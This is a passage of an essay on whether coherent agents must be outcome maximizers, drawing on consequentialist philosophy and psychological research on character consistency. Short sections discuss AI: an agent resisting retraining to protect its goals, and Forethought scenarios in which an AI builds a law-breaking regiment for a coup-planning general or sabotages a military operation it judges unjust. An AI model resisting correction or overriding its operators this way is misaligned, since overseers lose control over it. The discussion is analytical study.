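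With a weight of 10, Nora would lie as soon as one lie could prevent eleven by other people. If she would refuse to lie however many lies by other people it would prevent, her own lie must have what the philosopher Schroeder, in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, calls infinite disvalue, or avoiding it must take strict priority over everything else. The first term also covers only what she says now, so the function is new at each moment. If that term subtracted 10 for every lie she ever tells, she would lie today to prevent five of her own lies next week, because that would score −10 rather than −50.

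With those adjustments, honest Nora can be represented as a maximizer at every moment of her life, and nothing about her has changed. Dreier later argued that a moral theory and its rewritten version are the same view in two notations, much as 100 degrees Celsius and 212 degrees Fahrenheit are the same temperature.

### What the rewriting hides

Schroeder mainly objects that a moral theory explains its verdicts as well as giving them. Nora may refuse to lie to the manager because she respects him, and no number in the function represents that reason. Even philosophers who build these models for practical purposes concede that the models "either misrepresent or make opaque such justifications".

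A single scale also hides differences between kinds of wrong acts. Schroeder describes a doctor who secretly vaccinates children against their parents' wishes. Many people would call this wrong but still think it had the better result. The rewritten theory ranks the doctor's act just below the least good permissible act, next to giving slightly too little to charity, so the scale doesn't show that the doctor did a lot of good.

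Emet, in *Agent-Relative Restrictions and Agent-Relative Value*, and Christopher Howard argue that the rewriting gets the explanation wrong. Howard says it makes someone who won't kill one person to save five seem mainly concerned to keep her own hands clean, when her reason is the value of the person she would have killed. Portmore (2021), in *Consequentializing Constraints*, thinks a consequentialist can keep that reason by adopting a Kantian theory of value. On this view, the duty to respect people comes first and explains why she ought to prefer the outcome in which she doesn't kill. That seems a fair answer to Howard, though the ranking of outcomes then adds little, because the duty of respect already settles what she ought to do.

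The polite guest can also have a ranking if "the medium piece when a bigger one is on the plate" and "the medium piece when it is the biggest" count as different options. But Dietrich and List warn that if each option's description includes the whole situation, no option ever occurs twice, and the ranking only restates the choices, as Shah's utility function does for the twitching robot.

Sen thought a modest amount of redescription was illuminating. In *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), he describes a guest at a garden party who would love to sit in the most comfortable chair. She is delighted if the host leads her to it, but she won't race the other guests for it. Her ranking takes into account how she came by the chair as well as where people end up sitting. Sen was happy to call her a maximizer, provided that what she ranks includes the act of choosing.

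Honest Nora is in the same position. She would be pleased if the phone lines really did fail, because she would like the five lies not to happen, but she won't lie to prevent them. In his earlier essay *Rational Fools* (1977), Sen calls this motive "commitment" and distinguishes it from sympathy. Someone who helps a stranger out of sympathy feels better when the stranger does, while someone who acts from commitment may expect to end up worse off and do it anyway. So it is risky to infer from a person's choices which results she would enjoy, or which she would work to bring about if she had more power.

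### Does the rewritten agent want money, or mind being changed?

Omohundro expects maximizers to gather resources and protect their goals. Calling Nora a maximizer can't make her more likely to do either, because the function was built to reproduce her existing behavior. To predict what she will do, we have to look at the two terms separately.

The first term, about her own lies now, gives her no reason to seek money, because she gets the best possible score on it by not lying, which she can do whether she is rich or poor. Any interest in resources comes from the second term. If Nora cares enough about other people's lies, she may raise money, honestly, for a campaign against them. An agent with the same first term but a second term for maximizing paperclips would buy up steel mills, also without lying. A constraint limits the means an agent uses, but the agent's other goals still determine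 how many resources it wants.

The rewriting does cause trouble when Nora is unsure of her facts. Suppose avoiding her own lies has strict priority over everything else, and she treats a remark with a one-in-a-million chance of being a lie as one millionth of a lie. She should then sacrifice anything else she values to halve that chance, or stop talking. Schroeder points out that many opponents of consequentialism would reject the calculation, because a Kantian looks at the principle a person acts on, and Nora knows whether she means to deceive. But an engineer who programmed the function literally would get a system that always put further fact-checking ahead of its other goals.

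Suppose Nora's employer plans to send her on a course that will make her a fluent liar by Monday. The lie minimizer will resist, and lie to get out of it if she has to, unless the new Nora would prevent more lies than she told. Honest Nora's first term gives her no reason to resist, because it covers only what she says today. That may reassure people who want to be able to correct an AI system, but the same term also gives her no reason to protect her honesty from her own choices. If a well-paid job next week requires lying, and she wants the money, taking the course scores higher on today's function.

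Most honest people would be appalled by that plan, so their honesty must include, beyond the first term, a desire to go on being honest.

### Honesty as an achievement

Someone could take this wish to an extreme and try to tell as few lies as possible over her whole life. Brown formalizes this as a ranking in which each person counts only their own violations, whenever they occur. Like Nora's function, the ranking is relative to one person, but unlike hers, it gives no special weight to the present.

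This small change alters behavior a great deal. The achiever will lie today if that prevents her from telling five lies next week. She will turn down a career in diplomacy, and she might move somewhere remote where nobody asks awkward questions, which savings would help her do. She will fight the training course, because any lies she told after it changed her would go on her record. Although she might look more scrupulous than anyone else in the office, she is an outcome maximizer whose outcome is about herself.

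People who care about their character probably follow the rule most of the time without thinking about their record, and occasionally act to protect that record, as when a recovering gambler stays away from the casino. How much this matters depends on how far they would go to protect it.

### Kindness, and knowing what a situation calls for

Honesty is an unusually favorable example for the argument from character, since one can be honest simply by not lying. But kindness involves wanting certain outcomes. A kind man whose neighbor is ill wants her to get better, and if she won't eat his soup, he will try something else or call the doctor. He is looking for ways to bring about a state of the world he prefers, and more money would often help him do so.

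He is not a maximizer because his ends are limited. He wants this neighbor to be reasonably well, and when she is, he goes home. Common sense also allows him to put himself first at times. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person has two tablets and needs both to relieve his own pain, while two strangers in equal pain need only one each. He may keep the tablets, although giving them away would relieve twice as much pain.

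Brown's 80-percent agent accepts any option at least 80 percent as good as the best one available. It roughly models a man who helps his neighbor well enough and then stops, and no single ranking of outcomes fits its choices. But a more powerful agent has better options available, so it has to meet a higher standard. A billionaire would have to do at least 80 percent of the good he could do, which would take up much of his life. The standard for helping "well enough" has to depend on the neighbor's needs instead.

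Kindness and honesty both take judgment. Aristotle held that virtue makes a person aim at the right things and practical wisdom makes her choose the right means to them. A doctor with both won't deceive a patient about a diagnosis, whatever the likely results. But she lets likely results guide almost everything else she does, including when she tells him, what words she uses, and who is in the room.

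Results can override even a constraint on how one acts. Most people would lie to save a life but not to prevent five small lies. The philosopher Frances Kamm suggests writing the threshold for such exceptions into the rule itself. For example, a rule that allows killing only when at least 50 lives are at stake is an absolute ban on killing to save fewer than 50. This is still a rule, but whoever follows it has to estimate how many lives are at stake.

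Philippa Foot, whose work helped revive virtue ethics, thought concern for results was part of good character. She argued that we can understand a "best outcome" only as the one a benevolent person would favor among the results of actions that justice permits. On her account, benevolence involves aiming at good results, and other virtues limit what a person may do to achieve them.

In real people, then, the difference between honest Nora and the lie minimizer is one of degree. Grace's household robot, with its huge collection of reflexes, would make a poor doctor. A wise person finds new means when the old ones fail, as an outcome maximizer does, but she does so for particular ends and stops when she has done enough. Premise 3, that people are not outcome maximizers, is plausible about a person's life as a whole but false about many short periods within it.

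### Why Forethought speaks of "character"

*The importance of AI character* (MacAskill and Davidson 2026, for the research group Forethought) defines character in AI systems as "a set of stable behavioural dispositions" that shapes how an agent handles ethically significant situations. Character in this sense need not resemble human character, and a system that rigidly followed a fixed list of rules would have it.

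One reader objected that "utility function" would have worked just as well. Forethought answered that the phrase suggests a system optimizing hard for some well-specified criterion. "Goals", and to a lesser extent "values", suggest that the system chooses actions by their results, and Forethought didn't want to assume that either. This is a good reason to prefer "character", but it doesn't show that the systems lack such goals. A lie minimizer also has stable behavioral dispositions, so she has a character on this definition.

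Some of MacAskill and Davidson's scenarios show why the difference matters. In one, a general planning a coup asks an AI system to build a regiment that is loyal only to him and able to break the law. The system obeys the law itself, but it has no rule against creating other systems that don't, so it does as he asks. Like honest Nora, it minds only its own conduct. In another scenario, a military AI with an admirable concern for the greater good decides that an operation is unjust and sabotages it. The president concludes that the company has built a dangerous ideological weapon, and a purely obedient model replaces the AI.

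They also suggest that some characters may be easier to instil than others. For instance, a preference against AIs holding power might be easier to train than a preference for some very specific outcome. Their evidence that character training helps at all is that alignment researchers have told them so. The preference against AIs holding power could be a rule against holding power oneself, in which case a system would turn power down, or a desire for AIs in general to hold as little power as possible, in which case it might seize some to keep five other AIs from getting it.

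## How consistently do people behave from one situation to another?

Early psychological studies cast doubt on Premise 1, that people are coherent, though it seems obvious to anyone who can say which of her friends are honest. Psychologists have been testing such judgments for about a century.

### Cheating at school

In the 1920s Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May studied children's character by giving them chances to cheat, lie and steal. They worked for the Character Education Inquiry at Teachers College, Columbia University, and published the results with colleagues in *Studies in the nature of character*, whose volumes appeared from 1928 to 1930. Croom (2014), in *Vindicating virtue*, counts 33 behavioral tests and 10,865 children aged 8 to 16, from 23 communities across the United States. The tests covered honesty, altruism and self-control in the classroom, at home, at play and in athletics.

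The average correlation between children's scores on two of the tests was only about 0.20, where 1 means that one score predicts the other perfectly and 0 means that it doesn't help at all. If honesty were a single trait that a child carried from place to place, a child who cheated on one test should usually cheat on the others, and the correlation should be high.

A correlation of 0.20 is weak. Suppose that half the children cheat on each of two tests. With that correlation, a child who cheated on the first has a 60 percent chance of cheating on the second, compared with 40 percent for a child who didn't. So a teacher who catches a girl copying learns only a little about whether she will steal.

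Opportunity mattered too. Time's *Cheater Children* describes May's tests on 245 pupils at a public school in Manhattan. When teachers watched so closely that copying was nearly impossible, 3 percent cheated anyway. When the teachers left the room or stopped paying attention, the cheaters started passing notes.

These were children, whose characters may be less settled than those of adults. But the psychologist Walter Mischel reviewed a much wider body of research in his 1968 book *Personality and Assessment*, and concluded that measures of a trait seldom correlate above about 0.30 with behavior in a particular situation. In the same kind of example, a correlation of 0.30 would make the odds 65 percent against 35.

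Many readers took Mischel to be saying that personality doesn't exist. In 1973 he complained that they had misunderstood him and that it was a waste of time to ask whether the person or the situation matters more (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character*, 2016). Psychologists still argued about that question for years.

### Why averages do better

Seymour Epstein gave the most influential reply in 1979. He thought psychologists had been relying too much on single acts. One exam question is a poor test of a student's mathematics, because she might have misread it or happened to revise that topic the night before. Over fifty questions, most of the luck cancels out. According to *Temporal Stability and Cross Situational* (2019), Epstein showed that measures of behavior in several domains also become more reliable when averaged over more occasions. *The Person-Situation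 Debate*, a W. W. Norton textbook chapter, explains that a person is sometimes shyer than usual and sometimes less shy, and these variations tend to cancel out.

The Spearman–Brown formula shows how fast this happens. If r is the average correlation between single acts and k is the number of acts in the average, then

reliability of the average = (k × r) / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r = 0.20 and k = 25, this gives

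(25 × 0.20) / (1 + 24 × 0.20) = 5 / 5.8 ≈ 0.86

If we averaged 25 acts for each person, then averaged 25 new acts of the same sort, the two sets of averages would correlate at about 0.86. The correlation would be 0.56 with five acts in each average and 0.71 with ten.

A correlation of 0.20 between single acts means that lasting differences between people account for 20 percent of the variance in those acts, and the particular occasion for the other 80. Averaging 25 acts leaves the first part at 20 but divides the second by 25, reducing it to 3.2. Lasting differences then account for 20 parts out of 23.2, or 86 percent of the variance in the averages.

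Averaging gives a better measurement of a person's usual level, but it doesn't make their behavior more consistent, and the next single act remains hard to predict. On the same assumptions, an average of 25 acts correlates with the next act at only about 0.42, and even an average of infinitely many acts would reach only 0.45. Mischel and Epstein can therefore both be right. You may know very well how honest your friend will be this year without knowing what she will do when a cashier gives her too much change.

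The acts also have to come from a fair mixture of situations. If all 25 come from one classroom, the average describes how a child behaves in that classroom but may predict little about her behavior at home.

### Are situations any stronger?

Another reply to Mischel was that 0.30 looks small only because nobody had measured the power of situations on the same scale. In an experiment published in 1973, John Darley and Daniel Batson sent students at Princeton Theological Seminary to another building to give a talk, which for some was about the parable of the Good Samaritan. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in an alley, coughing and groaning. Croom reports that 63 percent of those with time to spare offered some help, as did 45 percent of those in a moderate hurry, but only 10 percent of those who had just heard that they were late.

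In 1983 David Funder and Daniel Ozer converted the results of several famous experiments, including this one and Stanley Milgram's on obedience, into correlations of about 0.4. The effects of situations, which were supposed to be much larger than those of personality, were about as large as the trait effects that Mischel had found so disappointing.

This comparison is limited because the size of a situational effect depends on how much pressure the experimenter applies. Presumably even fewer students would have stopped if the building had been on fire. Funder and Ozer showed that a correlation of 0.30 is respectable by the standards of psychology, but this does not show that people are consistent.

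More recent work on honesty supports a modest role for traits. Earlier research had found that people cheat less if they score high on "Honesty–Humility", a trait measured by questionnaire. To estimate this link more precisely, Heck, Thielmann and colleagues, in *Who lies?*, reanalyzed 16 studies in which 5,002 people had one chance to gain by cheating. Thielmann (2023), in *Cheating to benefit others*, found that the link held even when a lie would benefit a charity. High scorers mostly stayed honest, and low scorers tended to lie even when they made no money from it.

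These high scorers look more like honest Nora from the previous section, who won't lie even to prevent other people's lies, than like someone who does whatever produces the best result. But no participant could prevent other lies by telling one, so the experiment can't rule out that some of them were trying to minimize the total number of lies.

### Patterns that an average hides

Mischel later looked for consistency within particular situations. He, Yuichi Shoda and other colleagues recorded how aggressive each child at a summer treatment camp was in situations such as when another child teased him or an adult counselor warned him.

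Suppose a camper named Ana lashes out eight times in ten when another child teases her and never when a counselor warns her, while another camper, Tom, shows the opposite pattern. If teasing and warnings are equally common, each child is aggressive four times in ten. A researcher who looked only at these averages would think Ana and Tom were alike, and one who compared each child's behavior in the two situations would think both were inconsistent. But a counselor who had known them for two weeks could predict when each was likely to lash out.

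Mischel and Shoda call this an if–then profile: if somebody teases Ana, then she lashes out. They found that children had distinctive profiles, which could stay stable even though the children's behavior changed with the situation. On their theory, a stable personality should produce such a profile, because each situation sets off particular beliefs, desires and fears, and these differ from person to person.

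What counts as the same situation also varies. A man may react defensively to criticism at both the office and the bowling alley, and an observer who sorted his behavior by location would miss the pattern.

If we may divide situations as finely as we like, every possible record of behavior fits some profile, just as every record fits the utility function that Rohin Shah wrote down for a twitching robot. So a profile is informative only if we fix it in advance and it then predicts new behavior, as when Ana's first two weeks at camp predict her third. The psychologist John Johnson complained that the theory just restates common sense in jargon. He may be right, but premise 1 requires only that the consistency be real, and common sense is enough to describe it.

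### Do people have character at all?

The philosophers John Doris and Gilbert Harman used the older experiments to attack the idea of character. "To put things crudely, people typically lack character," writes Doris (1998) in *Persons, Situations, and Virtue Ethics*. Harman went further in the abstract of his 1999 paper on PhilArchive, where he denies that there is any evidence for character traits in the relevant sense and says we should try to stop attributing them to people because doing so leads to much evil.

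Their target was what Doris calls a global trait. Someone with global compassion shows it repeatedly in similar situations and across very different ones, including those that make compassion difficult. Doris accepts that people can have "local" traits, which are stable across similar situations and may be as specific as helping to pick up dropped papers after finding a dime.

In a 1972 experiment, Alice Isen and Paula Levin left a dime in the coin return of a public telephone for some callers and not for others. A woman then dropped a folder of papers in front of each caller. Of the callers who had found a dime, 14 out of 16 helped her, compared with 1 out of 25 of the rest.

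In another experiment, people heard a crash and a woman screaming in the next room. Of those who were alone, 70 percent tried to help, compared with 7 percent of those sitting with a stranger who did nothing. In a version of Milgram's experiment, 65 percent of participants obeyed instructions to give an innocent man what they believed were electric shocks, all the way up to 450 volts. Doris notes that when Milgram described the setup to other people, they predicted that at most 1 or 2 percent would go that far.

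Some of this evidence now looks weaker. The dime study has had replication problems, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, although many other studies have found that mood affects helping. Its original figures amount to a correlation of about 0.85, roughly twice as large as the effects that Funder and Ozer examined, and a correlation that large might have made people suspicious sooner. The seminary study analyzed only 40 students, and its finding that 10 percent of hurried students helped is based on one student out of ten. Critics have also called for textbooks to drop Philip Zimbardo's prison experiment, another popular example.

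Milgram's result has held up better. In 2009 Jerry Burger repeated the procedure but stopped it at 150 volts for ethical reasons. He found that 70 percent of participants were ready to continue, compared with 82.5 percent at the same point in Milgram's version.

The evidence on bystanders is harder to interpret. Philpot and colleagues (2019) watched 219 CCTV recordings of public aggression in three countries and found that somebody intervened in 90.9 percent of them. This does not necessarily refute the experiment with the screaming woman, because on average there were about 16 bystanders and fewer than 4 of them intervened. A victim could be likely to get help even though most of the people present gave none.

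Even where the experiments replicate, they have a weakness as evidence about consistency, which is that each participant acted only once. They show that a small change in circumstances can alter what most people do. They can't show whether the same individuals are more helpful than others everywhere. The one hurried student who stopped in the alley may have been the kindest man in the seminary, in a hurry or not. To find out, one has to observe the same people in many situations, as Hartshorne and May did. (The same holds for a language model that has answered one question.)

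In *Errors about errors* (2002), Sreenivasan accepts the data but argues that the experimental situations do not adequately test anyone's character. In *The fundamental attribution error and Harman's case against character traits*, Clarke doubts that people misjudge each other as often in everyday life as they do in laboratories.

Doris argues plausibly that our friends may seem consistent because we see them in a limited range of settings, often the same ones. In *Character and Consistency*, a chapter of his 2002 book *Lack of Character*, he argues that a person's behavior is good evidence of a trait only if many people would have behaved otherwise in at least some of the same situations. For example, a colleague who has never stolen from a locked safe hasn't shown that she is honest, because most people wouldn't have stolen from it either.

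### Rare virtues and mixed traits

Defenders of virtue often reply that it was always supposed to be rare. Plato and Aristotle both thought so, and Aristotle wrote that most people avoid bad actions because they fear the penalties. On this view, it is no surprise that 65 percent of Milgram's subjects obeyed to the end. Doris objects that virtue loses much of its appeal if hardly anyone can attain it, because Aristotelians have usually presented it as something a good upbringing could produce.

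That is a real problem for a theory of how to live, but the argument from human character can still succeed, because it needs only one person as a counterexample. That person's consistency would have to have passed a serious test, though, and readers' general impressions of their friends would no longer be enough.

The philosopher Christian Miller thinks that most people do have global traits, but that these are neither virtues nor vices. He calls them mixed traits, because each combines morally good dispositions with bad ones. For example, someone might want to help people in distress but also be terrified of embarrassing herself. She runs to help if she hears a woman scream while she is alone, but stays in her chair if she is next to a stranger who seems unconcerned. Her behavior is inconsistent by the standard of compassion, but the same two motives explain both actions, and she may have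 them in every situation.

Miller's theory implies that most of our everyday judgments of character are false, since we call people honest or cruel when they are neither. Westra, in *In Defense of Ordinary Moral Character Judgment*, argues that the evidence doesn't support one of the theory's key predictions, and that ordinary judgments do identify real psychological properties of the people being judged. This disagreement matters less for premise 1 than it does for ethics, because both Miller and Westra think there is something stable in people to find.

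### What kind of consistency does the argument need?

If being coherent means behaving much the same from one situation to the next, most people aren't very coherent. They would then show only that an incoherent agent need not be a maximizer, which is much weaker than the argument's intended conclusion. Omohundro could accept that, because he never claimed that incoherent agents maximize anything.

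If stable character requires only a stable average or a stable if–then profile, premise 1 is better supported. There is good evidence for both, even though a person's behavior may vary a great deal from hour to hour. But this is dispositional consistency, which doesn't settle whether the person's preferences contradict one another.

Rachana Kamtekar, another defender of virtue, proposes a more ambitious kind of consistency. She argues that behavior can look erratic to an observer yet make sense given the person's own values, goals and plans. The Manhattan schoolchildren may be an example. A boy who cheats only when the teacher has left the room is not consistently honest, but his behavior fits a stable desire to get good marks without being caught.

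This defense of premise 1 makes it harder to defend premise 3, that people are not outcome maximizers. An outcome maximizer also behaves differently in different situations, because the actions that achieve its goals vary. The more of people's inconsistency we explain by their steady pursuit of goals, the more they resemble maximizers, when they were supposed to show that a coherent agent need not be one.

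The telephone callers' behavior is harder to explain in this way, because it is hard to think of a goal that would make picking up a stranger's papers worthwhile only for someone who has just found ten cents. If people really do respond to such things, they are poor outcome maximizers, but the same behavior also makes them look incoherent.

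## How can a trait be stable when behavior varies so much?

The psychologist William Fleeson answers that a trait is a range of behavior. On his account, an extravert has quiet hours like anybody else, but she spends more of her week talking, joking and taking the lead than most people do. How strongly she shows the trait at one moment is a state. If she recorded her states for a few weeks and counted how often each level came up, she would get a distribution with a center and a spread. Fleeson identifies the trait with that distribution, and he and Eranda Jayawickreme have developed this idea into whole trait theory.

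### Two weeks of reports

Fleeson (2001), in *Toward a Structure- and Process-Integrated View of Personality: Traits as Density Distributions of States*, reported three studies of everyday behavior that used a method called experience sampling. For two to three weeks, participants carried a handheld device and rated their current behavior several times a day. They used a scale from 1 to 7 for each of the Big Five, the broad dimensions used in most personality research: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability, and intellect (or openness to experience).

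The typical participant regularly acted at nearly every level of every trait. Fleeson's later review, *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* (2004), reports that the standard deviation of a typical person's behavior around her own average was larger than the standard deviation of different people's averages. People's behavior also varied as much as their happiness and distress did, which hardly anyone thinks of as fixed.

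Fleeson then averaged each person's reports separately for each of the two weeks. A person's average for one week was almost identical to her average for the other, and the two averages correlated at about 0.9 across people.

### The intraclass correlation

Both findings can hold at once, as a statistic called the intraclass correlation makes clear. It is the share of all the variation in a set of reports that comes from lasting differences between people:

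intraclass correlation = between-person variance / (between-person variance + within-person variance)

Suppose the variance of people's averages is 1, and the variance of one person's states around her own average is 3. The intraclass correlation is 1 / (1 + 3) = 0.25. We would expect the same correlation between two reports picked at random from each person, so it is comparable with the 0.20 that Hartshorne and May found between tests of children's honesty. For Big Five states, Bauditz, Gander and colleagues (2026), in *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations*, cite intraclass correlations from 0.18 to 0.33. Extraversion changes most from moment to moment, and agreeableness is comparatively steady.

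Suppose two people from the example, Maya and Ben, differ in average extraversion, with Maya's 1 point higher. If their states follow bell curves and each report is independent of the last, Ben has about a 34 percent chance of acting more extraverted than Maya at any given moment. Over a week with five reports a day, the chance that his average is higher than hers is less than 1 percent. A flatmate would therefore know that Maya is more outgoing, though someone who had met them both only once could easily think Ben was.

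The Spearman–Brown formula from the previous section gives the same result for a whole group. With an intraclass correlation of 0.25 and 35 reports a week, weekly averages should correlate at 0.92. Across the published range of intraclass correlations, the predicted value runs from 0.88 to 0.95. Averaging alone would therefore produce about the 0.9 that Fleeson reports, so explaining it doesn't require a special force that keeps people in character.

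The correlation is also between two neighboring weeks. Most people have the same job and friends in both, and someone who teaches five days a week will talk a lot in each whatever her temperament. *Does Intraindividual Variability of Personality States Improve Perspective Taking?* (Wundrack, Prager and colleagues, 2018) reviews evidence that, when rating themselves, some people favor the extremes of any scale and others the middle. Such a habit would make a person's reports look alike from week to week even if her behavior changed.

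This affects the averages less than it affects Fleeson's finding that the spread of a person's behavior is also stable, with some people reliably more changeable than others. Someone who averages 6.5 out of 7 has almost no room to vary upward, and someone who favors extreme answers will look changeable on every trait. When critics corrected for people's averages, earlier links between variability and poor adjustment disappeared. Later researchers corrected for both problems and still found that mood variability helps predict whether people manage to quit smoking. It seems safest to treat the stable average as well established and the stable spread as probable.

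### Is the variation a response to anything?

Fleeson also found that extraversion rose and fell with the time of day and the number of people present, and that individuals differed in how strongly they reacted to those cues. This suggests that a person's states don't vary at random, and that more than their long-run distribution is stable. The finding is close to Mischel's if–then profiles, though Fleeson also keeps the overall average that Mischel's critics wanted.

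*Investigating the association between social interactions and personality states dynamics* (Gundogdu, Finnerty and colleagues, 2017) used sensors to record part of the situation. For six weeks, 54 employees of an Italian research centre wore badges that detected by infrared when two wearers faced each other. Three times a day, they rated how they had behaved in the previous half hour. Changes in their self-rated behavior went along with changes in whom they had been facing. Agreeable behavior tended to bring out agreeable behavior in others, while openness tended to bring out its opposite.

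Their counts also show that behavior at one moment only weakly predicts behavior at the next. Employees who were on the extraverted side at one survey were on that side again three hours later 64 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for those who had been on the quiet side.

People respond partly to their own reading of a situation. Two commuters in the same traffic jam may behave differently because one feels trapped and the other is glad of an hour with her music. Bauditz and colleagues tried to separate the situation from people's perception of it. They put 189 people through six weekly online group discussions that followed a fixed protocol, so that everyone faced much the same situation, and compared them with 1,596 people reporting from daily life. In both groups, people's states varied with how they perceived the situation, and the links were small to medium. In daily life,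 some of these links changed strength or even reversed depending on where people were, whom they were with and what they were doing. Since participants rated both their own behavior and their situation, their mood may have affected both ratings. The evidence that people respond to their surroundings is good, but it leaves much of the variation unexplained.

### Do moral traits work the same way?

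The argument from human character depends more on traits like honesty and kindness than on traits like talkativeness. But when Fleeson and Jayawickreme discussed virtue, they claimed growing support for their theory at least for normal traits that are not obviously virtues.

Wagner and Gander (2024), in *Character strength traits, states, and emotional well‐being*, describe two earlier projects that tracked honesty, fairness, compassion and moral courage in everyday behavior. People who behaved relatively well on one occasion tended to do so on others, and the researchers called the consistency high. Wagner and Gander then asked 199 German-speaking adults, mostly young women, to record each day for two weeks how much they had shown strengths such as bravery, kindness and forgiveness. For most strengths, a person's daily entries varied a good deal, but the average of those entries matched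 the person's general self-description well.

Wagner and Gander also tested a distinction between strengths that suit almost any occasion, such as kindness, and strengths that need a particular one, such as forgiveness, which requires that someone has wronged you. As they expected, this difference helped to predict how much each strength varied. A brave woman who has one frightening day in two weeks will look brave only on that day, mostly because the other days didn't call for bravery.

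These results seem to support moral consistency much more strongly than Hartshorne and May's do, but the methods differ in a way that favors the diaries. Hartshorne and May checked whether children actually cheated, while the diaries rely on self-report, and someone who cheated might still write that he had been honest. Most days also offer an adult no strong temptation to lie or steal, so a run of honest entries may show only that she wasn't tempted. The diaries make it likely that people differ consistently in ordinary decency, but they provide little evidence about who would resist temptation.

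### What produces the states

A distribution describes behavior without explaining it. *Whole trait theory* (Fleeson and Jayawickreme, 2015) therefore divides a trait into a descriptive part, which is the distribution of states, and an explanatory part, which is the set of "social-cognitive mechanisms" that produce them, such as a person's goals and ways of interpreting events. Suppose Maya wants to make friends. When she walks into a room of strangers, she sees a chance to do so and starts talking. Ben thinks the same strangers are judging him, so he stays by the door. If each of them tends to interpret such situations the same way every week, each will have a stable average, even though both will act differently at home than they do among strangers.

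Effort may also pull people back toward their usual level. Gallagher (2010) proposed that acting against one's own trait takes more effort than acting in line with it, and participants' reports from daily life supported this. For example, a quiet man can be outgoing at a party on Friday but may not have the energy to do it again on Saturday.

### Extraversion as a means

Goal pursuit is the mechanism that matters most to premise 3, that people are not outcome maximizers. McCabe and Fleeson (2012), in *What Is Extraversion For?*, had people report over ten days how extraverted they were being, what they were trying to do and how they felt. Eighteen goals selected by the researchers predicted 74 percent of the variance in state extraversion. The goals accounted for much of the difference in extraversion between people and much of the variation in each person's extraversion over time.

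In a follow-up, *Are Traits Useful?*, McCabe and Fleeson (2015) found that differences in goals explained almost half the variance in extraverted and conscientious behavior. Their subsequent experiment supported the view that the goals caused the behavior. They describe traits as tools. For example, a student might be quiet in the library because she wants to finish an essay, and noisy that evening because she wants to be liked.

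This is awkward for the argument from human character. If people adjust their extraversion and diligence to suit their goals, then on at least two of the Big Five traits they behave more like the lie minimizer than like honest Nora. A defender can't treat traits as separate from goal pursuit and then offer stable traits as evidence that people aren't pursuing outcomes.

The 74 percent figure probably overstates the connection between goals and behavior. The same person reported both at the same moment, and some goals almost describe the behavior that serves them. Someone who says she is trying to entertain her friends, for example, will seldom also report being withdrawn. The researchers also chose the goals with extraversion in mind. But the later figure of almost half is still large, and the experiment is evidence that the connection isn't just in the wording.

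A better defence is that these goals last for minutes or hours. An outcome maximizer may also have many small goals, but it adopts each one because that goal serves a ranking that covers everything it does. McCabe and Fleeson's results don't require such a ranking. The student's wish to be liked this evening need not serve the same end as her wish to finish the essay, and she need not trade one off against the other at a fixed rate.

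We still need to explain why Maya sets out to make friends in so many situations and Ben in so few. Perhaps each has calculated what will best serve some further end. Or perhaps Maya is simply drawn to company when it is available, in which case the trait is still part of the explanation, as a tendency to adopt certain goals. We can't tell which is true from people's reports of what they are trying to do at the moment.

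Margolis and Lyubomirsky (2020) told participants to act extraverted for one week and introverted for another. Their well-being rose in the extraverted week and fell in the introverted one. If they had already been as extraverted as was best for their happiness, telling them to be more so shouldn't have helped. This suggests that they either weren't maximizing their own well-being or were doing it badly. Gallagher's point about effort may partly explain the result, since a week may be too short for the strain to show. The participants could also have been maximizing something other than happiness. Still, it is hard to argue that they had tuned their behavior to happiness, which is what people are most often said to maximize.

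### A distribution contains no ranking

In whole trait theory, people are coherent in the sense that the overall distribution of their behavior is stable, even though their behavior varies with the situation. To describe Maya, a psychologist needs to know how often she acts at each level of a trait, and how that changes with who she is with and the time of day. This description doesn't include which states of the world she prefers, and a utility function would add nothing to it. It resembles Dietrich and List's rules, which assign a set of acceptable actions to each situation, except that it gives probabilities.

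But Maya might have a ranking even though the description leaves it out. A salesman who cares only about his commission may be cheerful with customers and silent over his paperwork. Because his weeks are much alike, his average extraversion barely changes. His distribution could be identical to that of a man who just likes people. To tell them apart, one would have to change what cheerfulness earns. The first man would stop being cheerful if the company replaced his commission with a fixed salary.

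Both men have dispositional consistency, so a stable distribution is equally compatible with premise 3 and with its denial.

### Over years and decades

Two weeks is a short time over which to judge whether character lasts. Over longer periods, psychologists distinguish rank-order stability, which is whether people keep their places relative to one another, from average change, which is whether the group's average shifts. If everyone in a school class became more conscientious by the same amount by age 30, rank-order stability would be perfect even though everyone had changed.

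Brent Roberts and Wendy DelVecchio (2000) combined 152 longitudinal studies in *The Rank-Order Consistency of Personality Traits From Childhood to Old Age*. Over a gap of about seven years, the correlation between a person's earlier and later scores was 0.31 in childhood, 0.54 in the college years, 0.64 at age 30, and about 0.74 between 50 and 70. Wiebke Bleidorn and colleagues (2022), in *Personality Stability and Change*, synthesized newer studies with 178,503 participants. They also found that rank-order stability rises through early life, but it increased little after 25. Average trait levels shifted toward greater maturity, and emotional stability kept increasing across the life span.

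With a correlation of 0.74, an adult who is more conscientious than most people has about a 77 percent chance of still being so seven years later. Traits are much less stable over fifty years. *Sixteen Going on Sixty-Six* (Damian et al., 2019) compared 1,795 Americans' descriptions of themselves in high school with their descriptions fifty years later. The average correlation was 0.23, or 0.31 after correction for measurement error. Even with a correlation of 0.31, a teenager in the more conscientious half of the class has only about a 60 percent chance of being in that half at 66. Average trait levels had also shifted by about half a standard deviation, mostly toward greater maturity.

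The claim that people keep a recognizable character is therefore reasonable over a decade or two of adult life, but weak over the whole period from school to retirement.

### Changing on purpose

Some of this change is deliberate, or people would like it to be. According to Hudson et al. (2018), roughly 85 to 95 percent of people say they want to move toward the socially desirable end of each Big Five trait. In their fifteen-week study, students could take on weekly challenges such as starting a conversation with a stranger, and those who completed more of them changed more in the direction they had chosen. Accepting a challenge without completing it didn't help. Other attempts have had less success. In *You can't always get what you want*, Lücke, Quintus and colleagues call the earlier evidence mixed and suggest that researchers had paid too little attention to how important and feasible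 each goal was.

Omohundro expects a maximizer to protect its goals from change. People who sign up to change their own personalities seem to do the opposite, and nostalgebraist emphasized how readily humans welcome such changes. But if McCabe and Fleeson are right that extraversion and conscientiousness are largely tools for pursuing goals, a maximizer would also want to improve them whenever it could. A better test would be whether people welcome changes to a trait they value for its own sake.

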